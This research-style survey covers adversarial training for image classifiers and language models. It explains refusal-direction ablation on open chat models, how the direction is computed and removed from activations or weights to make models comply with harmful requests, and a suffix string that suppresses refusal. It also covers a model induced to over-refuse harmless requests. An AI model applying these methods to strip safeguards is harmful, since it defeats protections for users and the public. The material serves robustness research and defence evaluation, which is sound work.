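# Attacks built from an adversarially trained model's own internals

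## Adversarial training and the refusal vector

Adversarial training is a method for making a neural network behave well when someone interferes with it. During training, a search procedure looks for small disturbances that make the network fail, and the developer adjusts its weights until those disturbances do little harm. Researchers developed the method for image classifiers and later applied it to language models, where they mostly want to prevent the model from complying with harmful requests.

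Suppose a developer has trained a language model in this way, and the model still refuses harmful requests under the disturbances used in training. An attacker then downloads the model, runs it on some harmful and some harmless requests, and records its activations, the numbers its layers compute while producing an answer. The attacker uses these activations to calculate a new disturbance specific to this model. The earlier training might help against it or make no difference. It might also make the model more vulnerable, because it changed the activations the attacker uses.

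### One objective, three placements

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote adversarial training as a minimum over weights of a maximum over perturbations:

min over θ of E[ max over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

Here θ stands for the weights, x for an input whose correct answer is y, and E for the average over the data. L is the loss, which grows as the network's output gets further from y. S is the set of perturbations the adversary may use, typically every δ of size at most ε. For each input, the adversary picks the δ in S that raises the loss most, and the developer looks for weights that keep this worst-case loss low on average.

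Mądry and colleagues worked with images and let the adversary change each pixel by at most a small fixed amount. Finding the exact inner maximum is impractical for a large network, so they approximated it by repeatedly stepping in the direction that raises the loss and pulling the perturbation back whenever it left S. For each of five images, searches from 100,000 random starting points around the image ended at much the same loss. They took this as a sign that an attacker who follows gradients will not find a perturbation with much higher loss, though they granted that isolated points with higher loss could exist.

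If the loss is low for every δ in S, no perturbation in S can fool the network. In practice the loss never gets that low everywhere. "Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks" reports that, under the strongest attacks tested, its best network for handwritten digits was more than 89% accurate and its network for small colour photographs was 46% accurate. However well the training goes, it gives no guarantee against perturbations outside S.

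The adversary can act on a network's hidden activations instead of its input. *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training* (Casper, Schulze and colleagues, 2024) splits the network into an early part f, which turns the input x into hidden activations f(x), and a late part g, which turns those into an output. Without an attack, the network computes g(f(x)). A language model also has an embedding step, E(x) in the table below, which replaces each token (a word or word fragment from a fixed vocabulary) with a vector.

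| Form of adversarial training | Output under the perturbation | What δ changes |
|---|---|---|
| Input | g(f(x + δ)) | the input itself, such as the pixels of an image |
| Embedding | g(E(x) + δ) | the vectors that represent the tokens |
| Latent | g(f(x) + δ) | hidden activations at a chosen layer |

The minimum, the maximum and the bound on δ stay the same. Casper and colleagues note that embeddings are in effect a language model's first hidden state, so the embedding form is the latent form with the cut between f and g placed as early as possible.

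Text needs the embedding form because tokens are discrete. An adversary can brighten a pixel by one percent, but it cannot move a word one percent of the way towards another word. An adversary restricted to real text must swap or append whole tokens, and with a vocabulary of 32,000 there are about 10^45 ways to fill ten positions. Xhonneux, Günnemann and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks*, judged that this kind of search takes too much computation to run inside a training loop. They perturbed the embeddings instead, which lets the adversary follow gradients as it does with pixels, and they limited the size of δ at each token position to at most ε. An earlier method, which searched for real token sequences during training, needed about 128 times as much computation per adversarial example and 299 times as much for the whole training run.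 *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory* (2026) still gives the computation needed to find strong prompts as the reason for switching to embeddings.

The drawback of this shortcut is that the model trains against inputs nobody could type, because, as *MixAT* (2025) points out, a perturbed embedding generally matches no token in the vocabulary. Only experiments can show whether the model then withstands prompts that people can type.

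Latent training perturbs a model's hidden activations, which are further from anything a user could enter. Casper and colleagues chose hidden layers because activations there represent the network's concepts in a more compressed and abstract form, and they expected some failures that are hard to trigger through the input to be easier to trigger there. They wanted protection against problems that developers had not foreseen, such as jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's refusals) and trojans (hidden triggers planted through the training data). They explicitly excluded attackers with access to the hidden activations from their threat model. Testing latent training against such an attacker therefore goes beyond the protection it was designed to provide, but it is a natural test to run because the training and the attack both disturb the hidden activations.

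### Refusal as a direction

Language models learn to refuse mainly through safety fine-tuning, which is ordinary supervised training on examples of refusing harmful requests. *Latent Adversarial Training Improves the Representation of Refusal* (Abbas, Petrova and colleagues, 2025) describes how developers usually collect prompts that people have written to provoke bad behaviour and add them to the training data. They sometimes include harmless prompts that look similar, so that the model does not refuse too much. Although the collected prompts may be hostile, the procedure does not search for the worst disturbance of the current model.

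The effects of this training appear in the residual stream. A transformer, the architecture of most current language models, keeps a running vector at each token position. The vector starts as the token's embedding, and each layer reads from it and adds its own result, so at any depth it is the sum of the embedding and all earlier layers' additions. In *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) treat this stream as the channel through which layers communicate. In a large model it can have tens of thousands of dimensions, so different information can be stored along different directions. What one layer adds stays there unless a later layer removes it.

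The refusal vector is a direction in that stream. To obtain it, one takes the mean activation on harmful requests, at one layer and token position, and subtracts the mean activation on harmless requests at the same place. Dividing the result by its own length gives a unit vector r. Ablation then removes from an activation x its component along r:

x' = x − r(r·x)

The dot product r·x measures how far x extends along r, and the formula subtracts exactly that much.

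In a two-dimensional example, the activations on two harmful requests are (7, 1) and (3, 9), with mean (5, 5), and the mean on harmless requests is (2, 1). The difference of the means is (3, 4), and dividing it by its length, 5, gives r = (0.6, 0.8). For the harmful request at (7, 1), r·x = 4.2 + 0.8 = 5, so ablation subtracts 5r = (3, 4) and leaves (4, −3). That point has no component along r, since 0.6 × 4 − 0.8 × 3 = 0. The other harmful request moves from (3, 9) to (−2.4, 1.8). The two now average (0.8, −0.6), and the harmless mean moves to the same point. Ablation always makes the means coincide, because the refusal vector is the difference between them and ablation removes everything along it. Components at right angles to r are unchanged.

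In the notation of adversarial training, ablation is a latent perturbation with δ = −r(r·x). For the request at (7, 1) it is (−3, −4), with length 5. Unlike the perturbations used in latent training, it is found by averaging rather than by searching for the highest loss, and no ε limits its size. It also acts at every layer and token position, whereas Casper and colleagues perturbed one chosen layer. Ablation can therefore easily fall outside S, where the min-max objective gives no guarantee. However, *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training* (2026) cites a finding that ablating refusal is close to the worst perturbation for a model's safety. If that is right, training against near-worst latent perturbations should have some effect on ablation, though it could make the attack either weaker or stronger.

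### The experiment on 13 chat models

The attack goes back to *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* by Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024). They computed a refusal vector for each of 13 open chat models from the Qwen, Yi, Gemma, Llama 2 and Llama 3 families, with between 1.8 and 72 billion parameters. The unmodified models refused nearly all of 100 harmful instructions. Ablating the vector lowered their refusal rates and led them to give unsafe answers. When the vector was instead added on 100 harmless instructions, the models began to refuse. Gemma 7B, for example, refused to list the health benefits of yoga on the grounds that yoga could be dangerous.

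Both results, from removing the direction and from adding it, are needed to support the title's claim. Harmful and harmless requests differ in many ways, so their mean activations will differ too, and that difference may have nothing to do with how the model decides whether to refuse. But removing the direction weakens refusal, and adding it makes the model refuse harmless requests. These effects are much better evidence that the model uses the direction.

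How much refusal survives depends on the set-up as well as the model. Arditi and colleagues also ran the attack on 159 harmful requests from HarmBench, a standard test set, and used a classifier to count how often the model complied. Llama 2 7B complied with 79.9% of the requests without a system prompt (the standing instructions that a developer places before a conversation), but only 22.6% with its default one. The system prompt hardly mattered for Qwen 7B, which complied with 74.8% without it and 79.2% with it. With their default system prompts and no attack, Llama 2 complied with 0.0% and Qwen with 7.0%. An attacker who holds the weights can leave out the system prompt, so the higher figure for Llama 2 is the more relevant one.

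Most of the altered models still scored about as well as the originals on tests of general knowledge, science and school mathematics. Scores fell consistently only on a test of truthfulness, by between 1.0 and 3.5 points for the largest model of each family. Some of that test's questions, such as those on conspiracies and misinformation, are close to topics that models refuse to discuss. Arditi and colleagues also showed that one can build the same change permanently into the weights, with identical effect, for less than $5 of computing even on a model with 70 billion parameters.

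They present their results as an existence proof. Their extraction method relies on several heuristics and is probably not the best one. They do not claim to know what the direction represents, and it could be harm or danger as much as refusal. It may also not be the only one, since *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) finds distinct directions for different kinds of refusal. Newer models are not always more resistant to the attack. Young (2026), in *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?*, compared an older and a newer release in five pairs of open models and found that, after refusal directions were removed, the newer one kept between 1 percentage point less refusal and 37 points more than the older one.

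### Who can mount the attack

Ablation requires white-box access, meaning the attacker must be able to read and change the model's weights and activations. Everyone has this access to an open-weight model. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien et al., 2026) notes that once the weights are public, users can modify the model as they like and switch off any filter that came with it, and the developer cannot reliably recall the copies.

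Someone who can only send prompts to a hosted model cannot do any of this, because they cannot read or change the residual stream. A prompt can still have a partly similar effect. Arditi and colleagues found that appending one nonsensical string to harmful requests strongly suppressed the component along the refusal vector in Qwen 1.8B. That was a single string on a single model, and finding such strings is a different problem from computing a difference of means. The company that hosts a model can also filter requests, limit their rate and cut off a user. Brugere, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *INSEP*, contrast these options with the position of a developer who releases the weights. That developer has one chance to train in a defence, after which an attacker can use as much time and computing power as they like on the finished model.

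It matters which model the refusal vector comes from. In an own-vector attack, or self-attack, the attacker computes it from the activations of the model under attack. In a borrowed-vector attack, it comes from another model, such as the one the developer started from before the extra training. Borrowing can only work if the two models use similar directions for similar things, which is plausible when one is a further-trained copy of the other. An attacker who has the weights has little reason to use a borrowed vector unless it works better, so a defence for open-weight models should at least be tested against the own-vector attack. Borrowed vectors also help experimenters work out how much of an attack's success is due to the model and how much to the vector.

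### Three claims to keep apart

Let U be the undefended model, meaning the released model before the robustness training under study, even if it has had safety fine-tuning. Let D be the same model after that training, and let u and d be the refusal vectors computed from U and D respectively. Write R(M, v) for the share of harmful requests that model M still refuses after ablation with vector v. "Adversarial training does not help against ablation" can then mean any of these:

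- The training gives no protection: R(D, d) is about the same as R(U, u).
- The training makes the model worse than the undefended one: R(D, d) is clearly below R(U, u).
- The training makes the attacker's tool stronger: R(U, d) is below R(U, u), so that the same model refuses less when the vector comes from D.

The claims about protection and about harm also apply to other attacks, though for image classifiers the measure is classification accuracy instead of refusal. In their work on latent adversarial training, Casper, Schulze and colleagues found that adversarial training had made some image classifiers more vulnerable to other attacks. The claim about the tool applies only when an attacker can extract something from one model and use it on another.

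Each claim needs its own comparison, and own-vector figures alone can mislead. Abbas and colleagues found that a latent-trained Llama 2 refused less often than its comparison models when they attacked each with its own vector, but this doesn't by itself show that the training weakened the model. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an undefended model U refuses 40% of harmful requests under its own vector u and 20% under d, the vector from a defended model D, while D refuses 50% under u and 30% under d. D refuses more often than U under either vector. It scores lower in the own-vector comparison, 30% against 40%, only because d is the more effective attack vector. An attacker who has both models could also use d on U and reduce its refusal rate to 20%. Whether D is worse than U therefore depends on whether the attacker of U has access to d, which anyone can compute once the developer has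 published D's weights.

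## Image classifiers trained against one kind of noise

Researchers first found in image classifiers that defending against one attack can make another easier. After Mądry and colleagues trained networks to withstand small changes to every pixel, others attacked such networks by other means, such as rotating the image a few degrees or changing a few pixels a lot. The training had sometimes made the networks more vulnerable to these attacks. In *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, Tramèr and Boneh (2019) asked whether better training could fix this, or whether resisting one attack can make it impossible to resist another.

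### Many small changes or a few large ones

A norm measures the size of a perturbation, and the attacker's budget limits that size. The table gives three common norms and the budgets that Tramèr and Boneh allowed for each on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits. Each MNIST image has 784 pixels with values from 0 (black) to 1 (white).

| Norm | Size of the perturbation | Budget | Spread over all 784 pixels | Concentrated on few pixels |
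|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ | largest change to any one pixel | 0.3 | 0.3 each | still at most 0.3 each |
| ℓ1 | sum of all the changes | 10 | about 0.01 each | 10 pixels from black to white |
| ℓ2 | square root of the sum of squared changes | 2 | about 0.07 each | 4 pixels from black to white |

An ℓ∞ attacker can change every pixel slightly but cannot turn even one black pixel white, while an ℓ1 attacker can turn ten pixels white but can barely change each pixel if the change has to cover the whole image.

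### A task on which no classifier resists both attackers

Tramèr and Boneh proved their main result for an artificial task, which they took from earlier work on robustness. The label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and the classifier has to recover it from d + 1 numbers:

- The strong feature x₀ equals y with probability p, and −y otherwise.
- Each weak feature x₁, …, x_d follows a normal distribution with mean ηy and variance 1, where η is small.

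With d = 100, η = 0.2 and p = 0.95, a single weak feature has the same sign as the label only 58% of the time. But when y = +1, the sum of all 100 has mean 20 and standard deviation 10, so its sign matches the label 97.7% of the time, compared with 95% for the strong feature alone.

Suppose an ℓ∞ attacker can change every feature by up to 2η = 0.4. Shifting each weak feature against the label moves its mean from 0.2 to −0.2 and the mean of the sum from 20 to −20. The sign of the sum then matches the label only 2.3% of the time. The attacker can only lower the strong feature from 1 to 0.6, so its sign doesn't change and its accuracy stays at 95%.

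An ℓ1 attacker with a total budget of 2 has the opposite strengths. If it uses the whole budget on the weak features, it lowers the mean of their sum from 20 to 18, and the sum still has the right sign 96.4% of the time. If it uses the budget on the strong feature, it can turn a 1 into a −1, so a classifier that relies on that feature is never right.

| Classifier | No attack | ℓ∞ attacker | ℓ1 attacker | Average over both attackers |
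|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sign of the weak features' sum | 97.7% | 2.3% | 96.4% | 49.3% |
| Sign of the strong feature | 95% | 95% | 0% | 47.5% |
| Always answers +1 | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |

Theorem 1 of the paper extends the last column to every possible classifier. Write R(f; S) for the error rate of a classifier f when the attacker picks the worst perturbation in S for each input. With S∞ the ℓ∞ perturbations of size up to 2η and S₁ the ℓ1 perturbations of size up to 2,

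½ [R(f; S∞) + R(f; S₁)] ≥ ½.

So no combination of the features, however clever, beats the classifier that always answers +1.

In the proof, the ℓ∞ attacker takes an input with label +1 and shifts all its weak features by 2η, so they look like those of a negative input while the strong feature still looks like that of a positive one. The ℓ1 attacker takes an input with label −1 and flips its strong feature, which produces exactly the same distribution. The classifier therefore cannot distinguish the two cases, although the correct label is +1 in the first and −1 in the second.

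Let a be the probability that the classifier outputs +1 on such inputs, and b the probability that it outputs +1 on the mirror image, where the strong feature looks negative and the weak ones positive. Its accuracy is (1 + a − b)/2 under the ℓ∞ attack and (1 + b − a)/2 under the ℓ1 attack. These add up to 1, so improving accuracy under one attack reduces it equally under the other. An attacker who searches for the worst perturbation can only lower the total.

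Tramèr and Boneh call such a pair of perturbation types mutually exclusive, meaning that on a two-class task no classifier does better than chance on average against both. They proved nearly the same for ℓ∞ noise and small rotations or shifts. There, the attacker can move the strong feature to any of N positions among the weak ones. A classifier that relies on the strong feature then can't locate it, and one that ignores it has only the weak features, which ℓ∞ noise can reverse. The average error is at least ½ minus a term that shrinks like 1/√N.

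On this task, training against one attacker can also make a classifier much more vulnerable to another. A classifier trained without any attacker would rely mostly on the weak features, because together they are more accurate than the strong one. Training against the ℓ∞ attacker pushes it towards the strong feature. In the numerical example, switching entirely from the weak features to the strong one cuts accuracy under the ℓ1 attacker from 96.4% to 0%.

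The result depends on the attackers' budgets, though. If the ℓ1 budget is below 1, the attacker cannot change the sign of the strong feature, and a classifier that uses only that feature keeps its 95% accuracy against both attackers. Tramèr and Boneh also point out that the task is much simpler than real data. One kind of feature in it survives ℓ∞ noise and another survives ℓ1 noise, but none survives both. A photograph may well contain features that do.

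Both attackers in Theorem 1 also change the input. Extending the proof to latent training would require a perturbation of the input for one class and a perturbation of the hidden activations for the other that give the network's later layers the same values. Theorem 1 shows that a trade-off between two kinds of robustness can exist, but it gives no reason to expect such a pair of perturbations in a language model, so it doesn't establish a trade-off between input and latent robustness.

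### The cost on digits and photographs

To see whether real data behave similarly, Tramèr and Boneh trained one network per perturbation type and then others on several types at once. For each image, their "average" strategy trains on the worst perturbation of every type, while their "max" strategy trains only on the most damaging of these. They tested each network on 1,000 images. Union accuracy is the share of images that the network classifies correctly under every attack.

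| MNIST network | No attack | ℓ∞ | ℓ1 | ℓ2 | Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 99.4% | 0.0% | 12.4% | 8.5% | 0.0% |
| Trained on ℓ∞ | 99.1% | 91.1% | 12.1% | 11.3% | 6.8% |
| Trained on ℓ1 | 98.9% | 0.0% | 78.5% | 50.6% | 0.0% |
| Trained on ℓ2 | 98.5% | 0.4% | 68.0% | 71.8% | 0.4% |
| All three, "average" | 97.3% | 76.7% | 53.9% | 58.3% | 49.9% |
| All three, "max" | 97.2% | 71.7% | 62.6% | 56.0% | 52.4% |

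If a network could become robust to several types of noise without becoming less robust to any one of them, it could match the best specialist in each column. Its union accuracy could then reach 71.8%, the lowest of those three scores, provided that the images it got wrong in the other two columns were also ones it got wrong in the lowest-scoring column. The "max" network's union accuracy was 19 points lower than that.

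That was the worst case. With ℓ∞ noise and rotations on MNIST, the best network reached 83.8% accuracy out of a possible 91.4%. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, the best network reached 61.1% out of a possible 66.2% for ℓ∞ and ℓ1 noise. For ℓ∞ noise and rotations, it was 65.7% out of 71.0%. Tramèr and Boneh report that resisting several perturbations usually adds 5 to 10 percentage points of error.

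The trade-off in these experiments is much milder than in the theorem. The CIFAR-10 network trained on ℓ∞ and ℓ1 noise had a union accuracy only 3 points below its average accuracy over the two types. Most images were therefore safe against both kinds of noise or neither. The paper suggests that some images are easier to classify robustly. The CIFAR-10 networks also made no errors on the training data. They may have memorised those images because they could not learn features that resist both attacks.

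An attacker can also combine types of perturbation. Using part of the budget for a rotation and the rest for ℓ∞ noise reduced the accuracy of the MNIST network trained on both from 83.8% to 62.6%. On CIFAR-10, the same combination reduced it from 65.7% to 56.0%. Combining ℓ∞ with ℓ1 noise had little added effect, as the paper's analysis of nearly linear networks had predicted, and reduced accuracy from 61.1% to 58.0%.

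Training against one kind of noise mostly fails to protect a network against other kinds, rather than making it more vulnerable to them. The MNIST network trained on ℓ∞ noise scored 12.1% under ℓ1 attacks, about the same as the undefended network's 12.4%. The undefended network was already close to zero at these budgets, so a defence had little room to do worse. Some training also helped against attacks it did not cover. On CIFAR-10, the network trained on ℓ1 noise scored 53.4% under ℓ∞ attacks, compared with 0.0% for the undefended network.

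### Gradient masking

The ℓ∞-trained MNIST network's low accuracy under ℓ1 and ℓ2 attacks would have been easy to miss. When Tramèr and Boneh attacked it with gradient-based ℓ2 perturbations, it still classified 78.1% of the images correctly, compared with 74.7% for the network trained specifically on ℓ2 noise. An attack that uses only the network's predictions, and no gradients, reduced the ℓ∞-trained network's accuracy to 14.0%, while the ℓ2-trained network scored 81.7%.

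The reason lies in the network's first layer. It had learned filters of the form

z = max(0, α(x − 0.3)),

where x is the value of a pixel and α is positive. The output stays at zero until the pixel passes 0.3. Most pixels in an MNIST image are black background with value 0, and an ℓ∞ attacker with a budget of 0.3 cannot lift them over that threshold. Against that attacker the filter is an excellent defence.

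An ℓ1 or ℓ2 attacker can push a background pixel well past 0.3 and switch the filter on. A gradient-based search chooses which pixels to change by measuring how the loss responds to a tiny change in each one. The filter outputs zero for a pixel at 0.01, just as it does for a pixel at 0, so the loss is flat near x = 0 and its gradient does not show where the threshold is. An attack that tries larger changes and checks the results can still find it.

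This is gradient masking, in which damaging perturbations still exist but the gradients no longer lead to them. It also made the networks trained on all three norms look more robust than they were. No single gradient-based attack brought the "max" network below 70% accuracy, but its union accuracy was 52.4% once gradient-free attacks were included. Part of that gap arises because an image counts as lost in the union if any attack succeeds, but the gradient-free ℓ2 attack alone brought accuracy down to 59.7%.

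The masking was an unintended result of training, which rewards a network for a low loss under the perturbations that the search finds. A network can achieve this by resisting the perturbations or by making them hard to find. The MNIST networks made them hard to find despite being trained against a strong gradient-based attack, which earlier researchers had thought would prevent this.

Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) had already warned in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* that hidden gradients can make a defence look stronger than it is. The practical lesson is to test a defence with adaptive attacks, which are chosen with knowledge of how that defence works. For example, an attacker who has examined the thresholds in the first layer knows that gradients at black pixels are useless and will search for adversarial images another way. Reusing the attack from training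 cannot reveal this kind of weakness, because the network has learned to resist that attack.

An own-vector attack on a language model is adaptive in a limited sense, because its vector reflects whatever the training did to the activations. The attack uses no gradients, so masked gradients would not hinder it.

### Training that lowered robustness elsewhere

Tests can reveal harm only if the perturbations are mild enough that a model still has accuracy to lose. In *Transfer of Adversarial Robustness Between Perturbation Types*, Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019) tested such perturbations on full-size photographs from 100 ImageNet classes. They used five types: ℓ∞, ℓ2 and ℓ1 noise, changes to the frequency components used in JPEG compression, and elastic deformations, which shift pixels smoothly, as if the image were printed on rubber. They used several sizes of each type, for a total of 32 attacks,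 and ran every attack against networks trained on each type at a range of sizes.

Training on large elastic deformations generally raised accuracy against them but lowered it against all the other attacks. Because the pattern held across sizes, Kang and colleagues argued that it came from the type of perturbation and not from the particular sizes chosen. They also used a deliberately unbalanced selection of sizes to show that a narrow test makes some attacks look stronger than they are. Elastic perturbations are hard to optimise, and Kang and colleagues were not confident that their search had found the worst ones.

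Some pairs of noise types did not conflict. Networks trained on ℓ2 noise did slightly worse than networks trained on ℓ∞ noise under ℓ∞ attacks, but better under every other attack. So the choice of training noise can make a large difference against attacks the developer did not anticipate.

Gulshad, Metzen and Smeulders (2020), in *Adversarial and Natural Perturbations for General Robustness*, looked at everyday distortions such as blur, a dark spot over part of the image, or a wavy warp. They set the strength of each so that it lowered an ordinary network's accuracy by about 10 points. Training on worst-case ℓ∞ noise improved accuracy under that noise but lowered it on the naturally distorted images and, in four of their five datasets, on clean images. Training on random elastic deformations helped against both natural and adversarial perturbations.

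That last finding seems to conflict with what Kang and colleagues saw, but the two groups chose their training deformations differently. Gulshad and colleagues drew them at random, while Kang and colleagues searched for the most damaging ones, and the harm from training appeared when the deformations were large. Whether training on one kind of perturbation helps or hurts against another evidently depends on the type of perturbation, its strength, and how the developer picks it.

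### Several perturbations at once, from 2019 to 2026

Better ways of training on several norms soon followed. *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* (Maini et al., 2019) reported a union accuracy of 58.4% on MNIST with the same three budgets as Tramèr and Boneh. In its tests, simpler ways of combining attacks reached at most 42.1%, although Tramèr and Boneh had measured 52.4% for such a method. Because evaluations can differ this much, only scores from the same set of tests are worth comparing.

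*S2O* (2026) compares the 2019 method with later ones on CIFAR-10, using the same small network architecture and two sets of budgets. It also adds a training penalty on correlations between the network's weights, which it combines with a 2024 method by Jiang and Singh.

| Method | Union accuracy, ℓ∞ 2/255, ℓ2 0.5, ℓ1 12 | Union accuracy, ℓ∞ 8/255, ℓ2 1.5, ℓ1 12 |
|---|---|---|
| Tramèr and Boneh, 2019 | 56.4% | 35.6% |
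| Jiang and Singh, 2024 | 59.1% | 37.1% |
| The same with the *S2O* penalty, 2026 | 59.9% | 37.5% |

The gain over about seven years is 3.5 points at the smaller budgets and 1.9 at the larger ones. Larger networks may do better, but on this evidence the methods have improved slowly.

Many classifiers are still vulnerable to attacks that a single-norm test would miss. *Auto-ART* (2026) re-tested ten models from RobustBench, a public benchmark for robust image classifiers. On average, the models' accuracy was 12.3 points lower when averaged over several norms than under ℓ∞ attacks, and 23.5 points lower under each model's worst norm. Models trained on ℓ∞ noise were consistently weakest against ℓ1 attacks, which also defeated the ℓ∞-trained networks in 2019.

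In *Stabilizing Multi-Attack Adversarial Training via Bandit Optimization*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) considered 21 types of attack, including the three norms and artificial fog, snow and blur. They took a CIFAR-10 network that others had trained on ℓ∞ noise, fine-tuned it briefly on individual attack types and recorded how its accuracy changed under the other types. The changes added up to a net loss of accuracy. Training on the norms helped against most of the other distortions, but training on most of those distortions reduced robustness to the norms.

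In Theorem 1, no set of weights can resist both attacks, because the features that resist one fail under the other. Wang and colleagues instead attribute the loss of robustness to the path that training takes: fine-tuning on one attack moves the weights too far, out of the region where the network resisted the others. They derived a distance that the weights should be able to move without lowering average robustness. That distance is shorter when the attacks pull the weights in conflicting directions or when the loss surface curves sharply.

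If they are right, part of the damage is avoidable. Their method picks one attack per training step, favouring those that have recently helped most across all types. It raised weighted average accuracy under the 21 attacks from 33.5% to 51.8% on CIFAR-10. An existing method that computes all 21 attacks at every step reached 52.1%, but took about 20 times as long. An average can hide a bad result on one type, so these figures are less informative about an attacker who is free to choose which attack to use.

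Another approach is to use different weights for different inputs. *Robust CurveMoE* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) gives a few layers of the network four alternative versions, called experts. Three experts specialise in one norm each, the fourth specialises in clean images, and a small component called a router picks an expert for each input. On CIFAR-100, a harder set with 100 classes, the network classified 58.3% of clean images correctly. Its union accuracy was 18.2%, about 2 points above the better of two earlier methods. On a 100-class subset of ImageNet, union accuracy was 39.7%, with a similar gain.

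Theorem 1 still applies to routing because it covers every classifier, including one made of several experts. An attacker can also target the router itself, with a perturbation that makes it send an ℓ∞-perturbed image to the expert for ℓ1 noise, which may misclassify the image. Zhang and Wang therefore exclude highly specialised experts and use only versions of the network whose accuracy under their worst norm is within 2 points of the best available.

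## Image classifiers attacked at their hidden layers

An attacker with white-box access can change the activations that one layer of a network passes to the next without changing the image. In *Harnessing the Vulnerability of Latent Layers in Adversarially Trained Models*, Kumari, Singh and colleagues (2019) used Mądry and colleagues' method to train networks to withstand small changes to the image, then tested whether the networks also withstood small changes to their activations. They found that most of the hidden layers were easier to attack than the image.

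### Cutting the network in two

To attack a hidden layer, Kumari and colleagues cut the network after layer i into an early part h_i and a late part g_i, so that the whole network is

f(x) = g_i(h_i(x)).

The attack treats each late part of the network, g_i, as a classifier whose input is h_i(x), the output of the early part, instead of an image. The attacker looks for a small δ that makes g_i(h_i(x) + δ) wrong. When i = 0, the early part does nothing, so g₀ is the whole network and the attack is an ordinary input attack.

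The attacker needs a budget for δ at each layer. For CIFAR-10 images the usual ℓ∞ budget is 8/255 per pixel, but activations have no fixed scale, so a change of that size might be huge at one layer and negligible at another. Kumari and colleagues therefore ran an input attack first and recorded how far it moved the activations. They made the budget at layer i proportional to this shift:

ε_i ∝ average over test images of ‖h_i(x) − h_i(x′)‖∞

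Here x′ is the attacked version of x, and the norm is the largest change in any single activation. If input attacks change the most affected activation at some layer by 0.5 on average, the hidden-layer attacker may change each activation there by up to 0.5 times a fixed constant.

Across datasets, the part of the network after the cut was generally less accurate under this attack than the whole network was under an input attack. Accuracy tended to fall as the cut moved deeper, then recovered as it reached the last few layers.

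Even with matched budgets, the hidden attacker has more freedom than an input attacker. An input attack that moves one activation by 0.5 will usually move most of the others by less, and it can only produce combinations of changes that the early layers allow. The hidden attacker can move every activation by the full amount, in any combination. This extra freedom may account for some of the lost accuracy.

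### Why a robust network can have fragile parts

Kumari and colleagues explained the gap with Lipschitz constants, which measure sensitivity. The Lipschitz constant of f is the smallest number L_f for which

‖f(x + ν) − f(x)‖ ≤ L_f ‖ν‖

holds for every x and every change ν. If L_f is low, a small change to the input can only cause a small change in the output. For a network cut in two, the early part magnifies a change at most L_h times, and the late part magnifies the result at most L_g times, so

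L_f ≤ L_g L_h.

If both parts have low constants, the whole also has a low constant. But the whole can have a low constant even if one of the parts doesn't, because the product of the parts' constants is only an upper limit, and the whole can be far less sensitive than that.

A simple network takes a single number x as input. Its early part copies x into two activations, h(x) = (x, x), and its late part computes g(z₁, z₂) = 5z₁ − 4z₂. The whole network therefore computes 5x − 4x = x, and it labels the input "yes" when the result is positive. At x = 0.5, an attacker who can change x by at most 0.1 can only move the output to between 0.4 and 0.6, so the label stays "yes".

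This input attack moves each activation by 0.1, so we give the hidden attacker the same budget. It lowers z₁ to 0.4 and raises z₂ to 0.6, which makes the output 2.0 − 2.4 = −0.4 and changes the answer to "no". Measuring a change by its largest entry gives L_f = 1, L_h = 1 and L_g = 9. The late part is very sensitive to differences between its two activations, but the early part always makes them equal.

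No input x produces the activations (0.4, 0.6), so an attacker can exploit this weakness by overwriting activations but not by changing x alone. Ablating a refusal vector in a language model also requires the ability to overwrite activations.

### The comparison with undefended networks

Fragile hidden layers are evidence that adversarial training on inputs leaves part of the network unprotected. Showing that the training weakened those layers would require finding them more fragile than the same layers in an undefended network.

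Kumari and colleagues compared the sensitivity of the input-trained network with that of the undefended one. Around each test example, they estimated the largest ratio of the change in the output to the change that caused it, then averaged these ratios over the test data. The input-trained network as a whole was less sensitive than the undefended one, as expected, but its late parts were not consistently less sensitive. They took this as further evidence that the hidden layers are vulnerable. The result supports that conclusion, but it also suggests that those layers are about as vulnerable without adversarial training.

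The estimate is rough because, to save computation, they sampled changes by adding random noise instead of searching for the worst one. In a layer with many activations, random noise will rarely point in the most damaging direction, so they could have missed a difference that appears only under worst-case perturbations. Still, their results support the claim that input training gives hidden layers no protection, but not the claim that it harms those layers.

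### Reaching the hidden weakness through the image

A weakness in the hidden layers matters more if an attacker can exploit it by changing only the image. Kumari and colleagues built an attack that tries to do this. It first finds a perturbation δ to the hidden activations h(x) that fools the late part of the network, then looks for a permitted change μ to the image x that brings h(x + μ) as close as possible to h(x) + δ.

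On CIFAR-100, this attack lowered the input-trained network's accuracy to 22.87%, compared with 23.01% for the standard input attack. It was slightly weaker than the standard attack on CIFAR-10, where accuracy fell to 47.46% instead of 47.41%, and stronger on MNIST, where accuracy fell to 90.78% instead of 92.52%. These results are for the most effective layers, which were the first or second of those tested. This fits the example above, since deeper layers may have more perturbations that fool the late part of the network but that no permitted image can produce.

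*Piercing Through Adversarial Defenses with Latent Features* (Yu, Gao and Xu, 2021) presents an attack called LAFEAT. It trains a small extra classifier to predict the image's class from the activations at a hidden layer, leaving the network itself unchanged. It then searches for a change to the image that misleads both this classifier and the network's final output. The change must stay within the usual size limit, and the attack counts as successful only if the original network misclassifies the image.

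In a first experiment, Yu and colleagues attacked seven defended networks through the extra classifiers alone. Several lost most of the accuracy they had kept under the standard attack. The researchers concluded that evaluators should examine a network's hidden layers too, instead of treating the network as one function from image to answer.

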